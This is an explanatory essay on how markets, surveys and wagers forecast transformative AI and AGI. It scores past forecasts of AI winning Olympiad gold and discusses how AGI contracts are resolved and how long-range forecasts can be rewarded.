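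Central bankers disagree even about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, who raised his estimate of the natural rate modestly because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chair, expects AI to hold down costs and inflation, which would allow lower rates. Neither view requires TAI, and a rise of one point is small enough to have many possible explanations.

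### What share prices leave out

Chow and colleagues think share prices are harder to interpret than bonds, even though investors in AI companies are plainly betting on AI. Extinction would make shares worthless, while a boom could increase profits, so the two kinds of TAI push prices in opposite directions. Even a boom has an uncertain effect on the market as a whole, because it raises interest rates as well as profits, and higher interest rates make future profits worth less today.

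If dividends grow forever at the same rate as the economy, a share is worth its yearly dividend divided by r − g. If σ is 1 and impatience is 1%, the Ramsey rule sets r − g at 1% whatever the growth rate, so shares are worth 100 times their dividends with or without TAI. If σ is 2, raising growth from 2% to 30% cuts their value from 33 times dividends to about 3, so an investor who was certain that TAI was about to begin could still think the stock market too expensive.

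A single AI company can do better than the market, but its share price combines the size, timing and probability of its profits in one number. Suppose investors require a return of 8% a year and a share costs $1,000. That price is consistent with a certain payout of about $2,160 in ten years, a certain payout of about $4,660 in 20 years, or a 50% chance of about $4,320 in ten years. Nobody can infer the timing from the price without already knowing the size and probability of the payout.

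Profits can also be a poor indicator of TAI. AI companies could earn a great deal from better software in an economy that still grows at 3% a year, and Halperin thinks a boom like that of the late 1990s is quite possible. TAI could also arrive but earn its makers only modest profits, if competition drives down their prices or governments tax most of the gains. A chipmaker might prosper for years before either outcome became clear.

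Andrews and Farboodi found little systematic change in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's share price around the releases that seemed to move bond yields. Companies' spending gives a more optimistic signal. Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* that big technology companies' investment, combined with industry forecasts, implies high expected economic growth with great uncertainty. But executives who decide to build data centres may be far more confident about AI than the average bondholder, and a company may also build because it fears losing customers to a rival that does.

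## How did surveys and wagers do on AI questions already settled?

Many narrower questions about AI have been settled, although nobody can yet check what bond prices imply about TAI. One was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school pupils, by 2025. Experts, superforecasters, traders and two well-known writers on AI risk all gave a probability about three years ahead. Most thought it unlikely, but AI succeeded in July 2025.

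### The Olympiad forecasts of 2022

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. OpenAI said the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, as human contestants do, with no tools or internet access (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Two days later, Google announced that its own system had achieved the same score, 35 points out of 42 (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Both systems solved the first five problems and failed the sixth.

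Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in November 2021 about the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms of a bet the following February. An AI built before the contest had to win gold, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. They staked no money, but Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit as a forecaster if an AI succeeded.

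A larger group answered a few months later in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that the experts gave the actual outcome an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Unlike the usual unpaid survey, the tournament rewarded accuracy, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

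| Forecast | Date | Probability of gold by 2025 | What was at stake | Brier score (0 to 1, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% | Credit as a forecaster | 0.85 |
| Yudkowsky | February 2022 | 16% | Credit as a forecaster | 0.71 |
| Manifold price | Early 2022 | 40% to 58% | Play money | 0.36 to 0.18 |
| Tournament experts | June to October 2022 | 8.6% | Rewards for accuracy | 0.84 |
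| Tournament superforecasters | June to October 2022 | 2.3% | Rewards for accuracy | 0.95 |

Metaculus forecasts were close to Christiano's. During the 2021 argument, its forecasters gave the challenge about an 8% chance of being met by 2025, and their median date was 2039.

The market did best by a wide margin, but there are good reasons not to credit the traders with foresight. The range in the table comes from a single person, who thought 58% was far too high, bet the price down to 40% and complained that his money would be locked up until the question was settled. Long waits tend to leave unlikely events overpriced, so the wait alone could have kept this price high, and the high price would have looked like good judgement once the event happened.

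Incentives don't explain the ranking either. The superforecasters could earn rewards for accuracy and did worst, while Yudkowsky, with only his reputation at stake, did better than both tournament groups.

### Different rules in 2025

By spring 2025, play-money and real-money prices seemed to differ widely. A trader commenting on Manifold's play-money market *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad 2025* noted that real-money markets stood at about 30%, against 70% on Manifold. Kalshi's page for *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* also shows a price of 30 cents, with $88,019 traded.

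But the contracts had different rules. The Manifold market accepted any credible report, within a month of the contest, that an AI had scored well enough for gold. Kalshi's contract required that an AI had "won the gold medal" before 2026, and relied on the IMO Grand Challenge committee and the trading firm XTX Markets to verify it. The Grand Challenge had its own conditions, including that the AI be open source, and another trader suggested that this explained the gap.

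He may well have been right. The market-data site Struct lists a second real-money contract, with $1 million traded by 929 people, that relied on the Grand Challenge and a related prize. In its last listed trades, Yes cost a tenth of a cent, so traders gave it almost no chance. Yet Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* by the end of 2025, the market built around the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet, settled as Yes on 9 December after Christiano confirmed the result. A price of 30 cents could therefore have been a good forecast, or even too high, for a contract with the narrower rules.

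Metaculus questions had similar differences. *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) at one point had a median of April 2026 from 284 forecasters. *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* had a median of November 2025, but from only 15 forecasters. OpenAI's model succeeded in July, but it was an unreleased experiment and so fit neither question's description. Neither median can be scored against that result.

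Even with fixed rules, the price on Manifold was 85% at one point and 45% at another before the result was known. Traders had some reason for doubt, because leading language models had scored under 5% on the US olympiad's proof problems that spring, although a newer Google model soon reached about 25%. The price jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. Whether the market seems to have foreseen the result depends on which of the earlier prices is quoted.

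Traders also argued about what would count. Some thought the bet should settle early if a new model solved the 2024 problems without having seen them. Christiano ruled that by then only the 2025 contest mattered. He later wrote that he would have said 10% instead of 8% if an AI could attempt the 2025 problems at any time up to December. Manifold comments show that another trader stayed out of the market, partly because he couldn't tell whether the leading companies would put much effort into the contest.

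### People who know before the public

Employees of AI companies can know the answer to a question about AI before anyone else does. OpenAI's staff knew their model's score before the announcement on 19 July. If the price of Yes was still 45% when they learned it, someone who bought on that knowledge could have doubled their money when the price reached 93%.

Leaks can have the same effect. In 2024, an online article reported that Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal standard. The article was retracted, possibly because it broke an embargo, and Google DeepMind later announced the result itself. Manifold links the article with a 20-point rise in the price and the official announcement with a further 30-point rise. A trader who knew that the announcement was coming could have profited from both rises.

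Insider trading makes a price more accurate shortly before an announcement but can make it less accurate earlier. Outsiders who suspect they are betting against a company's staff will demand better odds or stay away, and then their information never reaches the price. Insider trading also makes late prices a poor test of markets against surveys, since those prices can reflect a result that no survey respondent could have known. Forecasts made years ahead are a fairer comparison, because a company's staff can't know the results of models that nobody has built.

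### Forecasts of AI benchmarks

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that progress beat expectations on four AI questions in the 2022 tournament. One was about the Olympiad, and the others were about the best score a language model would reach on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension).

| Question | Probability experts gave to what happened | Probability superforecasters gave |
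|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each figure is the probability of at least as much progress as occurred, a well-calibrated group should average about 50% over many questions, because progress would beat its median forecast half the time. Both groups averaged well below that, but how strongly this counts against them depends on how closely the four outcomes were connected. If the outcomes were independent, a calibrated group would average 24.6% or lower about 4% of the time, and 9.7% or lower about 0.1% of the time. If all four depended on one thing, such as how fast language models improved, those chances would be about 25% and 10%. The outcomes were surely connected, so the evidence that superforecasters expected too little from AI is weaker than it would be from four independent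 misses.

Experts beat superforecasters on all four questions, perhaps because they understood AI better. But experts in other fields were also optimistic about their own technology, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The climate experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, by more than superforecasters did. Specialists may expect a lot from whatever they work on, which makes their forecasts more accurate when a field moves quickly.

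Across all 38 questions settled so far, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules.

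The institute's newer panel of AI experts made a similar mistake. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel predicted the best score an AI would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. These percentages are scores, not probabilities, so some experts may have thought 33% quite possible.

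The experts' error is also smaller than it looks. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% equals about two problems, so it was short by about three. Four earlier models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total. The error is still large for a forecast about the following year, but a slightly different selection of problems could easily have changed the score by ten points. The problems also change over time. GPT-5.2 was tested on those from the third quarter of 2025, and later models could score lower on a harder set, though the institute says the question will still settle at 33% or more.

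Metaculus forecasters made the same mistake in a tournament on AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* checked where each outcome fell in the range forecasters had predicted, and found no bias across all the questions, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of relevant publications. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, although this could have been chance.

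The Metaculus results support moving forecast dates earlier for test scores, where people keep underestimating progress, but not for the spread of AI through the economy. This difference matters for TAI because its definition depends on economic effects.

### Won and lost wagers

Private bets on AI have also produced surprises, and not only for sceptics. Yudkowsky lost two bets in 2016, one against AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, in its match with the champion Lee Sedol, and the other against Donald Trump's election. In a comment on Caplan's post, he said he had been on the same side as the superforecasters both times. He didn't give the odds, so it is hard to tell from the losses how wrong he was. Someone who thought AlphaGo had a 40% chance of winning should have bet against it at even odds, despite expecting to lose such bets four times in ten.

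People who worry about powerful AI can also underestimate it, as Yudkowsky did with AlphaGo and again with the Olympiad. In his winning Olympiad forecast, he still considered failure five times as likely as success.

Another bettor wagered $500 with Michael Vassar, a former head of the institute that Yudkowsky founded, that an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2026. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* gives the terms, which copied a Metaculus question but dropped the requirement that the AI be open source. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed to settle any dispute. The results of July 2025 seem to meet these terms, but the bet would have stayed open under the original Metaculus wording. Two people betting with each other can drop a condition that neither cares about, which traders on an exchange can't do.

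Christiano's account of his own forecast shows how unrepresentative such bets can be. He and Yudkowsky couldn't find a disagreement that mattered more to their theories of AI and would settle in time, so they ended up with a question about a field in which Christiano had never worked as a researcher. Christiano later wrote that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the claim he most disagreed with, which was likely to be one of Christiano's weakest. Christiano at first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, then raised his estimate after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. He thinks his final figure was still too low because he wanted to stay consistent with what he had already said. Stating a forecast publicly can therefore make it less accurate, even when the forecaster is sincere.

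### How much one result can prove

When a single question settles as Yes, whoever gave the highest probability gets the best score. Someone who answers 100% to every question about AI would have beaten everyone else on the Olympiad question. If 8% was a reasonable estimate in 2022, an AI would still have won gold about one time in 12, and the least reasonable forecasts would then have scored best.

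Christiano measured how much a result should count in "bits" of credit, where one bit is a factor of two. Yudkowsky earned one bit when AI succeeded, because he had given success twice the probability that Christiano had. If AI had failed, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% probability of failure was barely more than Yudkowsky's 84%. By this measure, a reader who trusted the two men equally beforehand should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano first wrote this down as a rule and then withdrew it, since neither of them had thought very hard about the question. His caution seems right, because the rule would make each forecast a full test of a person's view of AI, and both forecasts came from a few hours' thought at most.

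The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how many questions a fair comparison needs. Suppose that milestones like this one happen 16% of the time. Each success then counts one bit in favour of a forecaster who always says 16% over one who always says 8%, and each failure counts about 0.13 bits against. The first forecaster gains only 0.05 bits per question on average, so it would take nearly 90 independent questions for the evidence to favour him by 20 to 1. Fewer questions are needed when the forecasts are further apart. If Manifold's 40% was right and the experts' 8.6% was wrong, about eight questions would be enough, but the forecasts from 2022 provide only one.

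Related questions provide less evidence about forecasting accuracy than the same number of independent questions. A survey that underestimated language models in 2022 would have been wrong on mathematics, reading and exam questions for the same reason. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of settled forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting, and settled forecasts that test different things are even rarer.

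Luck also affected the Olympiad result. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that five problems were just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved. With one more difficult problem, both companies might have missed gold, and the superforecasters' 2.3% would have looked excellent. Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth, in one of the same contests. The 2025 systems didn't solve it, which supported that forecast even though the gold medals counted against his other one.

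Inferring the probability of TAI from such a result is harder still. In 2022, Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of TAI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. This implies he thought a gold medal by 2025 was about twice as likely if TAI was coming by 2040 than if it wasn't. Failure should have lowered his estimate only to about 24%, since he already expected it. These are one person's guesses about how the two events are connected, and the tournament's results don't help check them, because its most accurate forecasters on short-term questions held much the same range of views about long-term risks as its least accurate ones.

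## What do surveys and markets now say about the arrival of AGI?

Forecasts that are still open put a 50% chance on AGI by dates ranging from about 2030 to some time after 2050. Traders and volunteer forecasters tend to give the earlier dates, and invited experts the later ones. This gap need not reflect a disagreement about AI, because the questions differ so much that one person could give most of these answers without contradiction.

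### The latest figures

AI Impacts, the research group that ran the 2023 survey of AI researchers, published a new survey in September 2026. Its respondents collectively gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey. They answered in December 2024, 21 months before publication and before the Olympiad results of July 2025.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median AGI date of 2050 from its expert panel and 2047 from superforecasters. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%, and their median date is some years later.

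In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for "weakly general AI". Both questions require an AI to pass a list of tests, but the list for the "first general AI system" is harder and includes using a robot to assemble a model car.

Kalshi runs contracts on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2027, 2028 or 2030. In early 2026, Yes cost 16, 28 and 48 cents respectively, according to the market-analysis site Octagon AI. Polymarket's similar contract for an announcement before 2027 stood at 12% in early June, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* By then, 504 people had traded $78,000 on it, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*. The Information found that traders on Manifold, which uses play money, gave even odds of AGI arriving before 2036.

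| Forecast and date | Reading | What has to happen | Who answers and what they risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, answers from December 2024 | 50% by 2042 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers; no money |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | Median of 2050 if AGI arrives before 2100 | Most panellists agree that AI beats a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Invited experts; no money |
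| Metaculus, July 2026 | Median of October 2032 | One AI system passes a fixed list of tests | About 1,900 volunteers; score and reputation |
| Kalshi, early 2026 | 16% before 2027, 28% before 2028, 48% before 2030 | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | Traders; real money |
| Polymarket, early June 2026 | 12% before 2027 | OpenAI or its official representative announces that it has created AGI | 504 traders; real money |

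Read as probabilities, Kalshi's three prices imply a chance of about 14% or 15% each year that OpenAI will make the announcement if it hasn't already. At that rate, the cumulative chance reaches 50% during 2030. The contract prices in the table all come from before September 2026, when OpenAI's president made a remark that may have moved prices.

### An announcement the company controls

Kalshi's 2030 contract pays if OpenAI announces by 31 December 2029 that it has attained AGI, according to the rule reproduced in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* The rule names OpenAI itself as the source and doesn't define AGI, so traders have to predict whether the company will apply a term on which researchers disagree to its own work. Fortune (2026) reports that some computer scientists avoid the term because nobody can measure it, and that others think companies like it because its vagueness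 makes it easy to claim progress.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026). An AI could meet either definition without meeting the other.

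Until April 2026, OpenAI also had a financial incentive to announce AGI, because its revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft were due to end once it reached AGI. The two companies then changed the agreement so that payments run through 2030 whatever OpenAI achieves. This should make an announcement slightly less likely. The price of a prediction-market contract on AGI can therefore fall because of a commercial negotiation, even if nobody's view of AI has changed.

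On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch briefing for the model GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era". Asked about AGI, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He also suggested that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*.

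Whether this was an announcement is open to interpretation. A trader holding Yes could argue that the company's president had said it at an official event, while one holding No could reply that he gave a personal opinion and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days earlier. Traders apparently still considered the question open on 7 September, when Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Says AGI Has Arrived* (2026) promised readers the odds on an OpenAI announcement before 2027.

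Brockman's remark causes more difficulty on Polymarket, whose rules accept a statement from an official representative or a consensus of credible reporting. ClearMarket notes that the rules name several sources but don't cover conflicts between them. Disputes go to UMA, a system in which someone proposes a result and holders of a digital token vote if anyone challenges it. Even a trader who is certain about the state of AI has to guess how these voters would interpret a remark like Brockman's.

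The remark also came with little evidence on the charter's definition. OpenAI's launch materials covered mathematics, puzzles and hacking, but left out GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. Tech Trenches considers GDPval the closest thing OpenAI has to a measure of that definition, although even a high score wouldn't prove that an AI could do whole jobs over many months.

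A contract that pays if any company announces AGI would be even easier to satisfy. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has also said that AGI has arrived. His claim wouldn't count under a contract limited to OpenAI, but traders could dispute whether a loosely worded contract covering the whole industry should already have paid.

### Small sums and unclosed gaps

The $78,000 on Polymarket's contract came from 3,371 trades, an average of about $23 per trade and $155 per trader. In June 2026, the contract had about $9,000 of liquidity, the money available for others to trade against. An OpenAI employee who knew about a coming announcement could have made little from this market, and an outsider had little reason to spend a week researching the question.

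People do bet on AI questions that will be settled soon. Polymarket's market on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June had drawn $1.82 million, more than 20 times as much. The Information reports that bets on one OpenAI model release reached nearly $10 million. The shorter wait probably explains much of the difference, but traders may also prefer questions with clearer rules.

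Elections attract far more money in total, but Polymarket's AGI contract is larger than the average election market. According to The Straits Times' *Prediction markets face US midterms test as election bets soar* (2026), traders wagered more than $1.48 billion on the 2026 US midterms, including nearly $67 million on the Texas Senate race. That total was spread over more than 28,000 markets, an average of about $53,000 each. The AGI contract is still a small market, and its price may be easy to move, since the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research group, found that relatively small bets could shift prices in political markets.

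Prices for similar contracts can also remain different. The Information once found that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI the following year. Suppose Yes cost 11 cents on one exchange and No cost 85 cents on the other. Someone who bought both would pay 96 cents and receive $1 whatever OpenAI did, as long as the two contracts settled the same way. Before fees and any interest the exchanges pay, that is a return of about 4% in a year, roughly what a savings account might offer, so a four-point gap can last even if everyone notices it.

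The trade could also lose money. If Kalshi had the lower price, the trader would hold Yes there and No on Polymarket. A remark by an OpenAI executive might then satisfy Polymarket's terms but not Kalshi's, and she would lose both bets. Part of the gap between two exchanges' prices may reflect such differences in the contracts' wording, so averaging the prices doesn't necessarily give a better estimate.

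Gaps within one exchange show a similar pattern. In early 2026, buying both Yes and No on Kalshi cost $1.01 for the 2027 and 2028 contracts but $1.05 for the 2030 contract. The amount above $1 is the gap between the prices at which a trader can buy and sell. The cost of tying up money would explain the wider gap on the longest contract, but three contracts on one day are only weak evidence.

### Survey answers under the same scrutiny

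Surveys avoid the problem of company announcements, but their results still depend on wording. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave even odds of machines doing every task by 2047, but of machines doing every job only by 2116, 69 years later. These answers are inconsistent. A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job, and the date for jobs should be no later than the date for tasks.

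Different respondents answered the two questions, so few individuals contradicted themselves. Before giving a date, those asked about jobs had to consider particular occupations, such as surgeon, and name one that machines would be among the last to take over. This may have led them to think of obstacles that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. It is hard to say which group gave the better forecast. Thinking about specific jobs could correct a careless answer, but it could also give the hardest cases too much weight. The new survey's date of 2042 would probably have been much later if the question had been about jobs.

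Forecasts also depend on whether the survey asks for years or probabilities. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year by which an outcome reaches a given probability, such as a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and asks others for the probability by a given date, such as within 20 years. Both forms should produce the same curve, but people given fixed years tend to imply later dates. Perhaps someone asked for the year with a 10% chance has to imagine an early arrival, while someone asked about the next ten years can answer zero.

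Some surveys ask how likely AGI is by fixed years, and the organisers then fit a curve through each respondent's answers to estimate when she would consider it 50% likely. If she gives 10% for ten years ahead and 20% for 20 years ahead, her 50% date could be 2060 or 2150, depending on the shape of the curve. The organisers' choice of curve can therefore affect the date more than her beliefs do.

They also have to combine thousands of curves into one. Suppose five researchers put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 95%, 60%, 20%, 10% and 5%. The mean is 38% and the median is 20%. The two highest answers pull up the mean, but the median would be the same if both had been 21%. Neither method is wrong, since the mean uses how strongly people hold their views, while the median gives less influence to extreme answers, including careless ones.

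Tom Adamczewski (2024) examined these choices in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, using the answers to the 2023 survey. He pooled the questions about tasks and jobs, since both describe full automation, and estimated that the median expert considered it 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. The survey's best-known result, a 50% chance by 2047, was for tasks alone. Much of the difference comes from including the question about jobs, so his figures don't correct that date, but they give a better idea of how uncertain the researchers were as a group.

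About 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 took part in their survey. If half of the participants expected high-level machine intelligence by 2047, they would make up 7.5% of everyone contacted. Without assumptions about those who didn't respond, the true share could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. The real error is surely far smaller, because people skip surveys mostly for reasons such as lack of time. But researchers interested in AGI may be more likely to answer and may also expect it sooner. A large sample wouldn't remove this bias.

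The expert panel's question depends on most panellists agreeing that AGI exists, so a forecaster has to predict her colleagues' judgement as well as the technology. If experts are slow to agree, the date will be later than the systems' arrival. Companies are likely to announce AGI too early, because an early claim can gain them attention.

### Correcting the price of one contract

Kalshi's 2030 contract shows why a price can differ from the probability of AGI. In early 2026, Yes cost 48 cents and No cost 57, so someone selling Yes would have received 43 cents. The midpoint between the buying and selling prices was 45.5 cents, which implies a probability 2.5 percentage points lower than the quoted price does. Thin trading could have left the price too high or too low by more than that, and we can't tell which from the price alone.

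Waiting for the payout has a modest effect on a price so close to 50 cents. The contract had about 3.8 years to run, and Kalshi paid 3.25% interest on positions. A trader who required a 5% annual return should have bought Yes only if she put the probability of Yes above 52%, and No only if she put it below 39%. About eight of the 13 points between those thresholds come from the wait, and five from the gap between the buying and selling prices. The thresholds are about equally far from the midpoint of those prices, so there is little reason to adjust the market's implied probability up or down.

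Long waits also tend to keep prices too close to 50%. Le's average correction for Kalshi contracts more than a month from closing would lower 45.5% to 44%, and his correction for politics would lower it to 42%. Neither correction comes from AI contracts, so the right size here is a guess. The payout dates are another reason to lower the estimate. If OpenAI announces AGI in 2027, holders of Yes are paid then, but holders of No can't be paid until the end of 2029. Buyers of No need a lower price to make up for the longer wait, which makes Yes look more likely.

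A change in how much traders value money after an announcement could matter much more, and its size is unknown. If traders thought a dollar would be worth a quarter as much to them, the midpoint would correspond to a credence of 77%. If they thought it would be worth twice as much, perhaps because they feared losing their jobs, the credence would be 29%. But the correction is probably small for this contract, because OpenAI could announce AGI while daily life was otherwise unchanged, and the winners would still need money. If traders expected to be a tenth richer, the credence would rise only from 45.5% to about 48%.

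The definition causes the largest uncertainty. Let a be the probability of an announcement, h the chance that OpenAI makes one if AGI exists by the deadline, and f the chance that it makes one if AGI does not. The probability of AGI is then

(a − f) / (h − f).

OpenAI may not announce AGI even if it arrives. Another company could build it first, and Google DeepMind was the favourite in two Manifold markets on AGI. OpenAI could also stop using the term "AGI", which its chief executive dislikes. The company may also announce AGI when none exists, by using a generous definition. In the table, the assumed probability of an announcement is 45%.

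| Chance of an announcement if AGI exists | 10% chance of a premature announcement | 30% chance | 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44% | 25% | 10% |
| 60% | 70% | 50% | 25% |

Nobody can estimate h or f from past cases, and both depend on what AGI means. A premature announcement may be unlikely if AGI means a system that passes a few demanding tests, but if it means machines that can do every task, including physical ones, OpenAI could easily announce success long before they exist. Someone who gave such machines only a 5% chance of arriving by 2030 could still consider 45 cents a fair price for Yes if she also thought a premature announcement 43% likely.

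## Can honest long-range forecasts be rewarded before the outcome is known?

Someone who forecasts AGI for 2045 would normally have to wait until then for a reward, and by that time she may have little use for it. Several methods let organisers pay her within days or a few years by comparing her forecast with something they can observe sooner, such as other people's forecasts, an early sign of progress or a later forecast of the same event. But if she expects this substitute to differ from the truth, she has a reason to predict the substitute rather than report what she believes about AGI.

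### Why paying on arrival favours early dates

Tournaments usually score a forecast when the event happens or the deadline passes, whichever comes first. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that this rewards people for exaggerating the chance of an early arrival. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2030 and another 20% chance of arriving in 2040, the deadline. Her honest forecast that it arrives by the deadline is 40%. Her payment is set by the quadratic scoring rule, and she collects it in 2030 if AGI arrives then and in 2040 otherwise. If she values money in 2030 twice as much as money in 2040, a discount of about 7% a year, her best report is 50%, because a good score is worth more to her if AGI arrives early.

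Hoga and Lehmann also report strong evidence, from tournament data supplied by Metaculus, that forecasters respond to this incentive. A question about when AGI will arrive can resolve early only if AGI arrives, so Metaculus's median of October 2032 may be somewhat too early. Paying everyone at the deadline would remove the bias, but a payment in 2040 gives people little reason to work on a forecast today.

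### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed paying forecasters for predicting one another:

1. The organisers recruit people with good forecasting records and divide them into two groups that can't communicate.
2. Each person predicts the median answer of the other group.
3. Once everyone has answered, the organisers calculate the medians and pay people more the closer they came.

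The Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers might produce accurate forecasts. If they all expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

Forecasters could also converge on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine asking how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Forecasters could guess zero, take 100 million from a quick search, or build a careful model that gives 500 million. If everyone expects the others to use the quick search, answering 100 million earns the highest reward. The careful answer is the only stable one if everyone knows that at least one participant always works hard, and if they all expect careful work to lead to the same number. The second condition is hard to meet for AGI, because careful forecasters disagree by decades about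 when it will arrive. They may find it easier to converge on Metaculus's published median.

A forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize should report a weighted average of her own estimate and the answer she expects from the other group. Suppose she gives AGI by 2035 a 10% chance, expects the other group's median to be 40%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. She should report 32.5%. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem in their model by assuming that each person, given her evidence, expects others to give the same answer as she would. But AI forecasters can see from published surveys that other groups disagree with them. A larger prize may make them work harder, but it also moves their answers closer to what they expect the other group to say.

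In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions that would settle within four weeks, such as the price of oil and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups, each with five $100 prizes. The table shows each group's typical error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

| How participants could win | Error of central forecast | Error across the full range forecast | Median time spent |
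|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Being closest to the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Being closest to superforecasters' answers | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring on the central forecasts. When participants also had to say how high or low the result might be, it produced about two thirds as much improvement as ordinary scoring, a statistically significant difference.

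This test favours the method, because the superforecasters were competing to predict the outcomes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* points out that participants may therefore have seen the superforecasters' answers as the best guide to the truth. Nobody can score a group on the arrival of TAI until the outcome is known, so two groups forecasting it would only be predicting each other's answers.

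A second study did use two groups that predicted each other. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021, while the actual figures were nearly 379,000 in 2020 and nearly 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. Two teams that make the same mistake can still earn the full reward for predicting each other, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

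The method also discourages people from using information that the other group lacks. Karger and colleagues reply that if each of 50 opponents has a 10% chance of finding a fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. This reply works for an obscure article, because anyone who finds it can show it to her teammates. But it doesn't work for an AI company's confidential results, so an employee who has seen them would do best to forecast as if she hadn't.

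Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the method for forecasts of threats to humanity's survival. No published experiment seems to have compared it with ordinary scoring on AI questions. The closest recent evidence is a 2025 experiment by Atanasov and others on unlikely events, described in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*. Scoring people against the crowd's combined forecast made them more accurate than paying them nothing for accuracy, and worked about as well as the Brier score.

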